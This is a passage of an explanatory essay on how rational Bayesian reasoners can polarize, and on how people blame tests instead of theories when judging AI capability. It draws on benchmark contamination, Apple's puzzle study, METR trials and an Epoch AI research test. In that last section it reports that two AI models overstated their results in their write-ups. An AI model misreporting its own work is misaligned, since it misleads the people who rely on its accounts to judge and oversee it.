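The enthusiast's likelihood ratio is 0.52 / 0.28, or about 1.86. Odds of 7 to 3 become 13 to 3, and the enthusiast goes from 70% to 81%. The skeptic puts the chance of harder problems at only 20%, which swaps the two likelihoods and gives a ratio of about 0.54. Odds of 3 to 7 become 3 to 13, and the skeptic goes from 30% to 19%. They agreed on every number in the table, but the drop widened the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 62.5.

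The drop also makes each of them surer about whether the rewording made the problems harder. The enthusiast's probability that it did rises from 80% to 86%, and the skeptic's falls from 20% to 14%. Each could sincerely say that the result supported everything they already thought.

The example depends on the second row, where a drop is more likely for the general reasoner. Suppose instead that harder problems gave a general reasoner a 60% chance of a drop and a memorizer an 80% chance. A drop would then count against the claim whether or not the rewording had made the problems harder, and both people would lower their estimates, the enthusiast to 61.5% and the skeptic to 15.8%. The gap would still grow, from 40 points to about 46, but this would not be polarization. Actual arguments about reworded benchmarks may be closer to this version, because a system that relies on memory will usually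 do worse on harder problems too.

### The death-penalty experiment

Much of the psychological work on polarization goes back to one experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. After reading both studies and some criticism of each, supporters reported an average shift of 1.4 points toward believing in deterrence, on a scale from −8 to +8, and opponents reported a shift of 1.8 points away from it.

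Both groups also thought the study supporting their own side was better conducted and more convincing. Lord and colleagues did not object to this, since people can have good reason to doubt a study that conflicts with what they believe, such as one reporting a herbal cure for cancer. They objected to people then using the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had shaped their judgment of it. Jern and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule sometimes requires this, and they describe two sets of assumptions under which it would.

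In the first account, participants think that researchers tend to find what they expect to find, and that most experts disagree with them about the death penalty. If the expert consensus is right, a study's result is correct 90% of the time. If the consensus is wrong, a study is equally likely to come out either way. A supporter starts out 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and sees a 20% chance that most experts agree, while an opponent has the reverse numbers. Reading the favorable study first moves the supporter from 80% to 93% and the opponent from 20% to 33%. The unfavorable study then lowers the supporter to 88% and the opponent to 12%. Both end up with more extreme views than they started with, because each can attribute the opposing study to researchers finding what they expected.

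The students' reports mostly followed this sequence. Both groups moved in the same direction after the first study and ended up further apart after the second. The exception was that supporters who read the unfavorable study second became slightly more confident after it instead of less.

The second account doesn't assume that anyone distrusts the researchers. Suppose that the deterrent effect can be very weak, weak, strong or very strong, and that a study reports the true strength 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. A supporter assigns a probability of 60% to "very strong", 20% to "strong" and 10% to each of the other two. An opponent assigns the same probabilities in reverse order. One study then reports a very weak effect and another a very strong one. They can't both be right, and the supporter has good reason to think that the first is wrong. The supporter's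 probability that the effect is strong or very strong rises from 80% to 85%, and the opponent's falls from 20% to 15%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out that the students reasoned in one of these ways. Other researchers doubt that much polarization took place. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, point out that several later experiments found polarization when researchers asked people how much their views had changed, but not when they compared people's answers before and after. The 1979 experiment relied on such self-reports and had no control group. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no sign in three survey experiments that unwelcome evidence strengthens the beliefs it contradicts. In one, they adapted the death-penalty materials and randomly varied how much evidence for and against people read.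 Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. Polarization is probably less common than the fame of the 1979 experiment suggests.

### An experiment with invented diseases

Nobody knows what the students in the death-penalty experiment assumed about researchers or effect sizes, so Jern and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could control more of the assumptions. They recruited 417 people online and showed them a chart of four fictitious diseases, with L1 and L2 in one class and Y1 and Y2 in another. The chart showed how many of 1,000 earlier patients with the same symptoms as a new patient had each disease. Participants judged which class the new patient's disease belonged to and how confident they were. They then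 saw two conflicting test results, one for each class, and judged again.

An example with milder numbers than the experiment's shows why the chart matters. Suppose Y1 has a probability of 40%, Y2 25%, L1 5% and L2 30%, so the Y class starts at 65%. Each test identifies the right disease 70% of the time, and a person sees two results, one for each class. If the results are Y1 and L1, a common disease and a rare one, then L1 is probably the mistake, and confidence in the Y class should rise to 82%. If they are Y2 and L2, then L2 is the more likely disease, and confidence in the Y class should fall to 50%.

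Some participants saw results that should have made them more certain, others saw results that should have made them less certain, and a control group saw results that named only the class and should have changed nothing. The experimenters also told some people that the tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right. Among those people, 43% of those who should have become more certain did, compared with 22% of the control group. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. Both differences were statistically significant on one-sided tests, as were the corresponding differences among people who weren't asked the extra question.

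The participants' starting beliefs therefore influenced which way they moved, as Bayes' rule requires. Many individuals still moved the wrong way: among people who did not get the extra question, the most common response to results that should have raised their confidence was to become less confident. Hardly anyone has feelings about L1 and Y1, so the people who correctly became more certain after conflicting results probably had no emotional reason to.

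### Why whole groups move apart

A third factor can explain why two people move apart, but Benoît and Dubra argue that it can't by itself explain why a population polarizes. In a 1991 experiment, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence an article about a false alarm that had put US forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials recognized the mistake. Supporters became more favorable to deterrence and opponents became more hostile. The safeguards had worked but the warning system had failed, and reasonable people can differ over which matters more. But if people's views on which matters more were unrelated to their views on deterrence, as many pairs of people would have come together as moved apart, and the two groups would not have polarized.

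Benoît and Dubra suggest that earlier evidence linked people's views on deterrence to how they interpret such incidents. Most of Plous's participants already knew about the false alarm. People who think safeguards matter most would have found incidents like it reassuring, which may be part of why they supported deterrence. People who think breakdowns matter most would have come to oppose it. More evidence of the same kind then moved each group further in the direction it had already taken.

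The same sorting can happen with reworded problems. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that the model is a general reasoner. One thinks there is an 80% chance that the testers' rewording method makes problems harder, and the other thinks 20%. When the model's score drops on a first reworded set, they move to 65% and 35%. When it drops again on a second set reworded by the same method, they move to 74% and 26%. They already held their views of the method when both were at 50%. But an observer who met them just before the second test would see an enthusiast and a skeptic move further apart, and might suspect each of choosing a view of the method to suit their opinion of the model.

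Benoît and Dubra prove a general version of this. They call evidence equivocal if it favors the claim in one state of the third factor and counts against it in the other. In the reworded-problems example, a drop has a likelihood ratio of 3 if the problems became harder and 1/3 if they did not. When people who have all seen the same earlier evidence see something new, everyone above some level of belief in the claim will move up and everyone below it will move down if and only if two conditions hold. The new evidence must be equivocal, and the earlier evidence must have had its higher likelihood ratio in the state where the new evidence favors the claim.

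Unequivocal evidence can still move two particular people in opposite directions. In one of their examples, murder rises in both of two places that adopt the death penalty, which counts against deterrence whatever the reason for adopting it. But the rise also suggests that places adopt the death penalty because murder is already increasing. One person in the example thinks deterrence is more likely if that is so, and their belief in deterrence rises from 50.1% to 50.2%, while another person's falls from 47.9% to 47.7%. Such evidence can't polarize a whole population, because people who are already nearly certain about the third factor, in this case the reason for adoption, all respond in the same direction.

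The theory implies that experts who know the same evidence and still disagree should be especially prone to polarize, since that evidence has already divided them by their views on the third factor it depends on. Unfamiliar evidence, which depends on a different factor, should move people in either direction, whichever side they are on. Experiments by Arthur Miller and colleagues in 1993 give this some support. People polarized over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, and the experimenters thought the detailed arguments about affirmative action might have been less familiar. Benoît and Dubra caution that the experiments were not designed to test their theory.

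If the theory holds for AI, the next ambiguous benchmark result should divide the people who follow benchmarks most closely. Mixed findings from an unfamiliar setting, such as a trial of AI in small-claims courts, should be less likely to split people along existing lines.

Benoît and Dubra suggest that settling the third factor would often be better than offering more evidence about the claim. In the reworded-problems example, testers could give both versions to people who have seen neither. If the two versions prove equally hard, the enthusiast falls from 81% to 44% and the skeptic from 19% to 12.5%. If the new version proves harder, they rise to 87.5% and 56%. Either way, the gap shrinks from 62.5 points to about 31. Another drop on problems reworded by the same method would have widened the gap.

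In Benoît and Dubra's model, people who start with the same prior eventually agree as independent evidence accumulates, but before then, another ambiguous study can push those with the strongest opinions apart.

### Evidence that two claims go together

The drop in the model's score moved the enthusiast and the skeptic apart on two questions at once, the model's ability and the difficulty of the problems. In Danenberg's account, learning how issues are related is enough to polarize people on several of them at once. In the paper's example, one person gives a probability of 5/8 that the liberal policy is best on the economy and 5/8 that it is best on immigration. Another person gives 3/8 to each. Both then learn that the same side has the best policy on both issues, but not which side. The first person's probability rises to 3/4 on both issues, and the second person's falls to 1/4.

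The same numbers can illustrate how people might polarize over the claims "AI is very capable" and "AI is very dangerous". Suppose an enthusiast about capability leans toward both claims and a skeptic leans against both. They then become convinced that the claims are either both true or both false, perhaps by an argument that AI would be very dangerous if and only if it were very capable.

| | Enthusiast before | Enthusiast after | Skeptic before | Skeptic after |
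|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Only "very capable" true | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Only "very dangerous" true | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Neither true | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |
| **"Very capable" true** | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |
| **"Very dangerous" true** | 62.5% | 75% | 37.5% | 25% |

The new information rules out the two mixed possibilities. The enthusiast thought "both" was three times as likely as "neither", and still does. For the skeptic, the ratio is reversed. The two people's views on capability and danger have become more extreme, although neither person has learned anything about how capable or dangerous AI is.

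This could only happen to people who think the claims go together, and many don't. Newport, for example, thinks the attempt to build superintelligence will fail but can still do damage. Others expect very capable AI that people can easily control. Many enthusiasts also think AI is safe, so they don't start with the leanings in the table.

If the two people had instead learned that exactly one of the claims was true, both would have moved to 50% on each claim and they would no longer have disagreed. Danenberg proves that, with two yes-or-no issues, learning that the answers match is essentially the only kind of public information that can polarize people on both issues and keep them polarized. When issues have more than two possible answers, other kinds of information can also do this. That information must leave extreme answers possible in both directions on every issue and must not clearly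 favor one side.

### Limits on rational polarization

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) shows a limit to these results. It considers beliefs about a single quantity, such as how much AI will add to economic growth. One set of beliefs is higher than another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as much probability to values above that threshold, and for some threshold gives more. Suppose two people use Bayes' rule, consider the same values possible and agree how probable the evidence would be at each value. If one person's beliefs start higher, no evidence can make them higher still while making the other person's lower.

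The proof starts with the two ends of the scale. A person's probability for a value rises when the evidence was more probable at that value than the person expected overall. The lower person can move down only if the evidence is at least as probable at the lowest value as at the highest, and the higher person can move up only if it is at least as probable at the highest value as at the lowest. Both can happen only if the evidence is equally probable at the two ends. It must then also be exactly as probable there as each person expected, so neither person's probabilities for the end values change. The same reasoning applies to the next values inward, and so on, so neither person's beliefs change at all.

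This is consistent with the second account of the death-penalty experiment, which involved a single quantity, the strength of the deterrent effect. The supporter and opponent moved apart only on the yes-or-no question of whether the effect was on the strong side. On the full scale, the supporter's probability of a very weak effect also rose, from 10% to 13%, because one of the studies reported such an effect. Two people can therefore polarize over a question like "Will AI transform the economy?" without polarizing over how much growth they expect.

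Baliga and colleagues also show that the result fails for people who are averse to ambiguity, that is, who dislike being unsure of the probabilities. Such people may depart from Bayes' rule to stick to the plan that seemed best in advance. This can polarize them after middling evidence, but never after the strongest evidence in either direction.

Danenberg extends the impossibility result to several issues at once. People can polarize on each issue separately, but a single result can't also move them apart on every combination of issues. In the capability and danger example, the skeptic became less confident of each claim but raised the probability that both were true from 12.5% to 25%. The enthusiast became more confident of each claim, yet both people lowered the probability that at least one was true, the enthusiast from 87.5% to 75% and the skeptic from 62.5% to 25%. Surveying people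 about only one claim at a time would miss these shared movements.

Under Bayes' rule, people also can't treat every possible result as support for the same belief. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. Background assumptions can justify many surprising inferences, but not this one. The enthusiast sees about a 45% chance that the score will drop when testers reword the problems. Since a drop would raise the enthusiast's belief from 70% to 81%, a steady score would have to lower it to 61%. A steady score would raise the skeptic's belief from 30% to 39%, so the test that polarized them could instead have brought them closer together.

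## Blaming the test instead of the theory

The enthusiast in the reworded-problems example could still claim that the model reasons, and explain its lower score by saying that the testers might have made the problems harder. Astronomers once defended Newton's theory of gravity in a similar way and succeeded, but failed when they tried it again. Gershman (2018) recounts both episodes in *How to never be wrong*. After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers noticed that its orbit didn't match Newton's theory. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unseen planet would explain the mismatch, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit didn't fit either, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it was there, but it didn't exist. Einstein's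 general relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

Newton's theory predicts an orbit only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses, background assumptions that connect a theory to a result, such as "no other large body is nearby". When a prediction fails, logic shows only that the theory or at least one of the auxiliaries is false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all beliefs, so philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine problem. AI tests also depend on auxiliaries. We can expect a model that can reason to score well only if the questions have answers and the model has room to write them down, and we can expect a model that can't reason to score badly only if it hasn't already seen the answers.

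### How to divide the blame

The philosopher Michael Strevens derived a formula in 2001 for how much a failed prediction should damage a theory. Call the theory h, the auxiliary a and the unexpected result d. If h and a were both true, d could not have happened. Then, as Gershman presents it,

P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory and thinks the auxiliary has a 50% chance of being true if the theory is true. After the failure, their confidence in the theory should fall to 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.45), or 82%. If they had given the auxiliary a 95% chance, it should fall to 31%. The failure multiplies the theory's odds by 1 − P(a | h), the chance that the auxiliary is false if the theory is true. Odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1 in the first case and 0.45 to 1 in the second.

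The person also loses confidence in the auxiliary. If they consider it independent of the theory, their confidence in it falls from 50% to 9% in the first case and from 95% to 66% in the second. Gershman stresses that holding on to a well-supported theory in this way follows from Bayes' rule and need not involve wishful thinking. Two people who are equally confident in a theory can also react very differently to the same failure if one of them trusted the test more.

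The philosophers Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied to Strevens in 2005 that the formula rests on an assumption that is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. The formula treats the result as showing only that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. This is exactly right only if the result is as probable when the theory is true and the auxiliary false as it is when the theory is false, and often it isn't. If the theory is true, an unspecified fault in the test may give the actual result only a 20% chance, while the result would have been nearly certain if the theory were false. In the first example, the theory's probability would then fall to 47% instead of 82%, so blaming an unspecified fault protects the theory less than the formula implies.

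The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes a more basic objection in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996), arguing that Bayesian calculations reconstruct how someone assigned the blame without showing that they assigned it correctly. In her example, taken from the philosopher Jon Dorling, the moon's motion was changing at a different rate from the one Newton's theory implied. Dorling's astronomer starts out 90% confident in the theory and 60% confident in the auxiliary assumption that tides are too weak to matter. The astronomer also thinks the observed rate is 50 times as probable if tides do matter as it would be if they didn't and Newton were wrong. Confidence in the theory then drops only to 89.7%, while confidence in the auxiliary drops to 0.3%. (With the same starting beliefs, Strevens's formula would have lowered confidence in the theory to 78%.) Anyone who swaps the numbers for the theory and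 the auxiliary will blame Newton's theory instead, and nothing in the calculation shows which numbers are right.

Mayo would have scientists test the auxiliary assumption separately. If the assumption has never passed a severe test, the anomaly is not a good reason to reject the theory or to conclude that the assumption is false. That seems the right standard for judging an excuse, though the formula still helps explain why people accept different excuses.

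Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, argued that scientists may adjust the auxiliary assumptions that form a "protective belt" around a theory's core, as long as the adjusted theory makes new predictions and some of them come true. Neptune passed this test because astronomers looked for the planet and found it. Vulcan was also a new prediction, but it failed. A third rescue predicted nothing new. Physicists once thought that light travels through a medium called the ether, and when an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to contradict this, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed electrical effects of exactly the size needed to explain the result. The philosopher Karl Popper complained that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". According to Mayo, Lakatos conceded that people can defend any core theory "progressively", so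 his test is better for judging one rescue than for deciding when to abandon a theory.

### Excuses for success and excuses for failure

Skeptics about AI's performance or generality have to explain its successes. One explanation is contamination, meaning test questions or answers were in the model's training data. Another is that a person helped more than the published account makes clear. A third is selective reporting, in which a company publishes only its best results.

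Independent evidence supports some of these explanations. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice tests and found that some commercial models could fill them in, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the tests. They also describe Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tried many versions of a model there and published only the best score. If ten equally good versions take the same noisy test, the highest score will on average be about one and a half standard errors above their true level. Human help is hardest to measure when a person and a model work together openly, as on the Riemann hypothesis, because checking the proof by computer doesn't show who contributed the important ideas.

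Contamination makes a high score weaker evidence that a model is capable. It can justify ignoring the score, but not treating it as evidence that the model is incapable. Suppose a capable model has an 80% chance of a high score, and an incapable one has a 20% chance, or 70% if it has seen the answers. Someone who thinks contamination is 10% likely should give a high score a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.25, or 3.2. Someone who thinks it is 80% likely should give it 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.3. Even the second person should move slightly toward believing that the model is capable.

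Enthusiasts may blame an AI's failure on poor elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompts, tools or computing budget didn't get the best out of the model. They may also say that the test was unfair or that the model is out of date, which is often true by the time a study appears. These excuses can make a failure uninformative in the same way. Poor elicitation is hard to rule out because there is always another prompt to try, but contamination is similarly hard to rule out for any test that has been on the internet. A review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable.

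### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which described a test of reasoning designed to avoid contamination. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of a high-school mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. The models may have seen the older questions, so the researchers chose four puzzles that they could make larger at will. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

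The researchers tested several reasoning models (LLMs that write out long intermediate steps before they answer), including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. All of them solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, they began to struggle at seven or eight disks, which take 127 or 255 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure on two of the puzzles made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and many skeptics took the paper as proof that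 the models don't reason at all.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, as it did in Apple's larger puzzles, so the graders had marked models wrong for failing to do something impossible. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version. They also noted that most models had already failed at three pairs, so their main finding didn't depend on the impossible cases.

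Lawsen first argued that the models failed at Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of space. The first version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. But that calculation wrongly assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step. Readers pointed out the error, and the corrected limit was 12 or 13 disks, well above where the models failed. Lawsen then proposed that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted an output in which a model said it would stop to keep its answer short.

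If the models failed mainly because they were keeping their answers short, the moves they did write should have been correct, but they mostly weren't. According to the revised Apple paper, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Fitelson and Waterman's objection applies here, because the details of the failure fit "the model makes mistakes" much better than "the model stopped early".

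Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both of Lawsen's explanations using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still ran into trouble at around eight disks, so limited space was at most a small part of the problem with that puzzle. It reliably solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had little difficulty when the boat held two, the size Apple had used for its three-pair puzzles. Its hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three. The complaint about unfair puzzles was right, and Apple's River Crossing results also didn't generalize to another reasoning model of the same year.

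Lawsen had also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they succeeded in nearly all of a small number of trials. This suggests they knew the procedure. But programs for Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data. A model that had only memorized the program would pass, so the result is weak evidence of reasoning.

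Accumulated small errors seem a better explanation. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 73% chance of finishing five disks, an 8% chance of finishing eight and about a 0.003% chance of finishing ten. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden loss of ability. If accumulated errors were the problem, checking each step should solve it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, confirmed that prediction on Tower of Hanoi in November. Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It asked a model for one move at a time, threw out answers that showed signs of confusion, and repeated each question until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, requiring a lead of k votes gives a chance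 of

0.99^k / (0.99^k + 0.01^k)

that the winning move is correct. With a lead of three votes, the system would have a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without an error. With a lead of four, it would have a 99% chance. Relatively small models without special reasoning training were good enough. The system's designers had divided the task into steps in advance, though, so its success is evidence about carrying out a plan and not about making one.

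Voting doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution to the checkers puzzle and found that errors clustered on a few hard steps. OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong on these steps more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. Taking one step at a time had failed, but when they had the model look several moves ahead, it solved a 195-move version in 76% of runs. The hard steps differed between models, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the particular model and not in the puzzle.

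Shojaee and colleagues were right that the models of early 2025 were unreliable over long sequences of simple steps, but their suggestion of a fundamental barrier has held up less well. Studies still report the collapse. For example, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, found it again on Tower of Hanoi but relied mostly on models from 2025. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Shojaee and colleagues had also tested, so an enthusiast can fairly call the evidence out of date.

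### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

A randomized trial can measure AI's usefulness in paid work more directly than puzzles can. In July 2025 METR published one, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on established software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mainly a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

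Skeptics could take this as evidence that AI tools don't live up to the claims made for them, and that users' reports of time savings are worthless. Enthusiasts could reply that the tools were already old and that AI helps people least when they know a project thoroughly. They could also point to the programmers' AI experience, which the abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes as moderate. METR foresaw that people would misread the trial. In a note on how it presented the finding, METR (2025) wrote that it tries to prevent predictable misinterpretations without distorting results to fit its own worldview.

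The excuse about old tools passes the first part of Lakatos's test because it predicts that newer tools will speed people up. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. For programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, it estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both estimates moved in the direction enthusiasts expected, but both intervals include no effect.

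By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the experiment. A growing number of programmers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR (2026) thought this probably made the estimated speedup too small. Participants also held back tasks on which they expected AI to help. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving per task is 25%. If programmers hold back four out of five of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure an average saving of only about 8%.

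Timing tasks had also become difficult. In its progress report for the same month, METR (2026) noted that many programmers now had AI agents working on several tasks at once. Someone who supervises three agents may take longer over each task and still get more done in a day. METR decided to redesign the study. Overall, it judged that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

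In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) sees this as part of a general problem. AI changes faster than researchers can establish solid findings about it, so a careful study may describe tools people no longer use. Less careful evidence arrives sooner but depends on more assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output there. The calculation assumes that the code is no worse or wordier than before, which a skeptic can reject while accepting the eightfold increase. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modeling.

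The excuse that the tools were old has therefore held up fairly well, though no one has a trustworthy measurement of how much the newer ones help. The later evidence doesn't show that the 2025 trial was wrong about the people and tools it studied. The programmers' refusal to work without AI is weaker support for enthusiasts than it might seem, because that trial found that people can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

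### Software tests with leaked answers and broken questions

Companies have often used a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified to show how well their models program. Models try to fix real problems in public software projects, and automated tests check whether the fixes work. By early 2026 the best scores were near 80%. In February OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. According to Landgrebe and Smith, its staff had checked 138 problems that a strong model could not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. The staff also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

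Both sides' excuses were correct in this case. Some models had seen the answers, as skeptics had said they might have, and memorized solutions make a model look better than it is. Many failures were also the test's fault, as enthusiasts had argued, because it rejected correct work, which makes a model look worse.

The flawed problems also limit how high a model can score without having memorized answers. If all 82 of them, out of 500 in the benchmark, were impossible to pass fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and any model that scored much higher would probably be relying on memory. The ceiling is uncertain because some flawed problems may still be passable and the auditors didn't examine the rest of the benchmark. But the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and one would expect more of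 those to be broken.

SWE-bench Pro is a newer benchmark meant to reduce contamination. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking but acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder. Less contamination and harder tasks would both lower scores, so the drop alone can't show how much each contributed.

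The audit gave skeptics what Mayo asks for, direct evidence that their auxiliary hypothesis was true, so those who distrusted that score were right. But it didn't show that memory explains AI's programming ability in general. Memory can't explain how AI systems found previously unknown security flaws in 2026, because the answers couldn't have been in the training data. Skeptics who think AI is bad at programming need another explanation for these results.

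### An attempt to invent a training method

Most arguments about how fast AI will improve depend on whether AI can do original AI research. Epoch AI tested one part of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

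A skeptic about pace can read this as a sign that models are good at routine research work but poor at having new ideas. The test avoided contamination for these two models, and its budget makes it harder to claim that they had no chance to experiment. The overstated write-ups also support skeptics' worries about selective reporting, because anyone who relied on the models' own accounts would have overrated the models.

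An enthusiast might answer that the test was too hard. People try many ideas for training AI, and Epoch AI compared the models with one that had worked. Most human researchers with the same budget might also fail to match it. The objection is reasonable, and giving human researchers the same task and budget would test it. Until someone does, the result shows that the models fell far short of a successful human idea, but not that they fell short of a typical human researcher.

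The enthusiast's other likely excuse is that the models were out of date. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better, as the enthusiast would expect. But these models had already been exposed to the human method, so their improvement may have come from either that exposure or greater ability, and it doesn't confirm the excuse. Even with this advantage, they didn't fully solve the task, which makes it harder to blame the whole failure on outdated models.

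This result is compatible with Kwa's disputed estimate that AI coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. AI could save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments even if people still had most of the important ideas. For now, the skeptical reading of Epoch AI's test has held up better than the objections to it, but that reading rests on one task and a result that is only two months old.

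### What repeated excuses cost

A person who explains away one bad result may be right, but each further excuse makes the theory less probable, as Strevens's formula shows. Take again a theory held at 90% and an auxiliary held at 50%. One failure lowers the theory to 82%. If three more failures follow, and each needs a separate auxiliary to be false, the theory falls to 69%, then 53%, then 36%. If a single false auxiliary explains all four failures, the theory stays at 82%, because the drop after the first failure already accounts for that excuse.

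Skeptics who think that models only reproduce what they have read can explain many benchmark scores by contamination alone. Contamination doesn't explain the new proofs and security flaws, so they need another explanation, such as extensive human help. The two explanations are mostly independent, and someone who needs both should lose more confidence in their view than someone who needs one. A skeptic about economic impact needs neither, because bottlenecks could limit growth even if every score were accurate.

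Enthusiasts who blame old models for every failure are making a single excuse, so it should count against their theory only once. But each time they use it, they imply that a better model would pass the same test. If several new generations of models failed too, the excuse should count more heavily against the theory. On Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen replaced one explanation with another when the first turned out to be wrong, and later results contradicted the second. Anyone whose confidence in the models' reasoning rested on those explanations should have lowered it each time one failed, even though the complaint about River Crossing was correct.

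## Agreeing on the scores and disagreeing about what they show

Two people can accept a test result, with no complaint about leaked answers or poor prompts, and still disagree about what it shows. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with even odds that a model has general ability rather than a narrower skill. They then learn that it passes 80% of tests of a certain kind. Ana thinks this pass rate is five times as likely with general ability as without it, so her odds become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. Ben thinks it is only half as likely with general ability as without it, perhaps because he expects a model with general ability to pass almost everything. His odds become 1 to 2, or 33%.

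More tests of the same kind won't bring Ana and Ben closer. Once they know the pass rate, the model has an 80% chance of passing the next test whether or not it has general ability, so the result has a likelihood ratio of 1. They will make identical predictions about every future test of this kind and still differ by 50 percentage points on how likely the model is to have general ability.

Savage's convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires people to agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Acemoglu and colleagues worked out what happens when people are unsure of those likelihoods.

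### How a small doubt about the tests can prevent agreement

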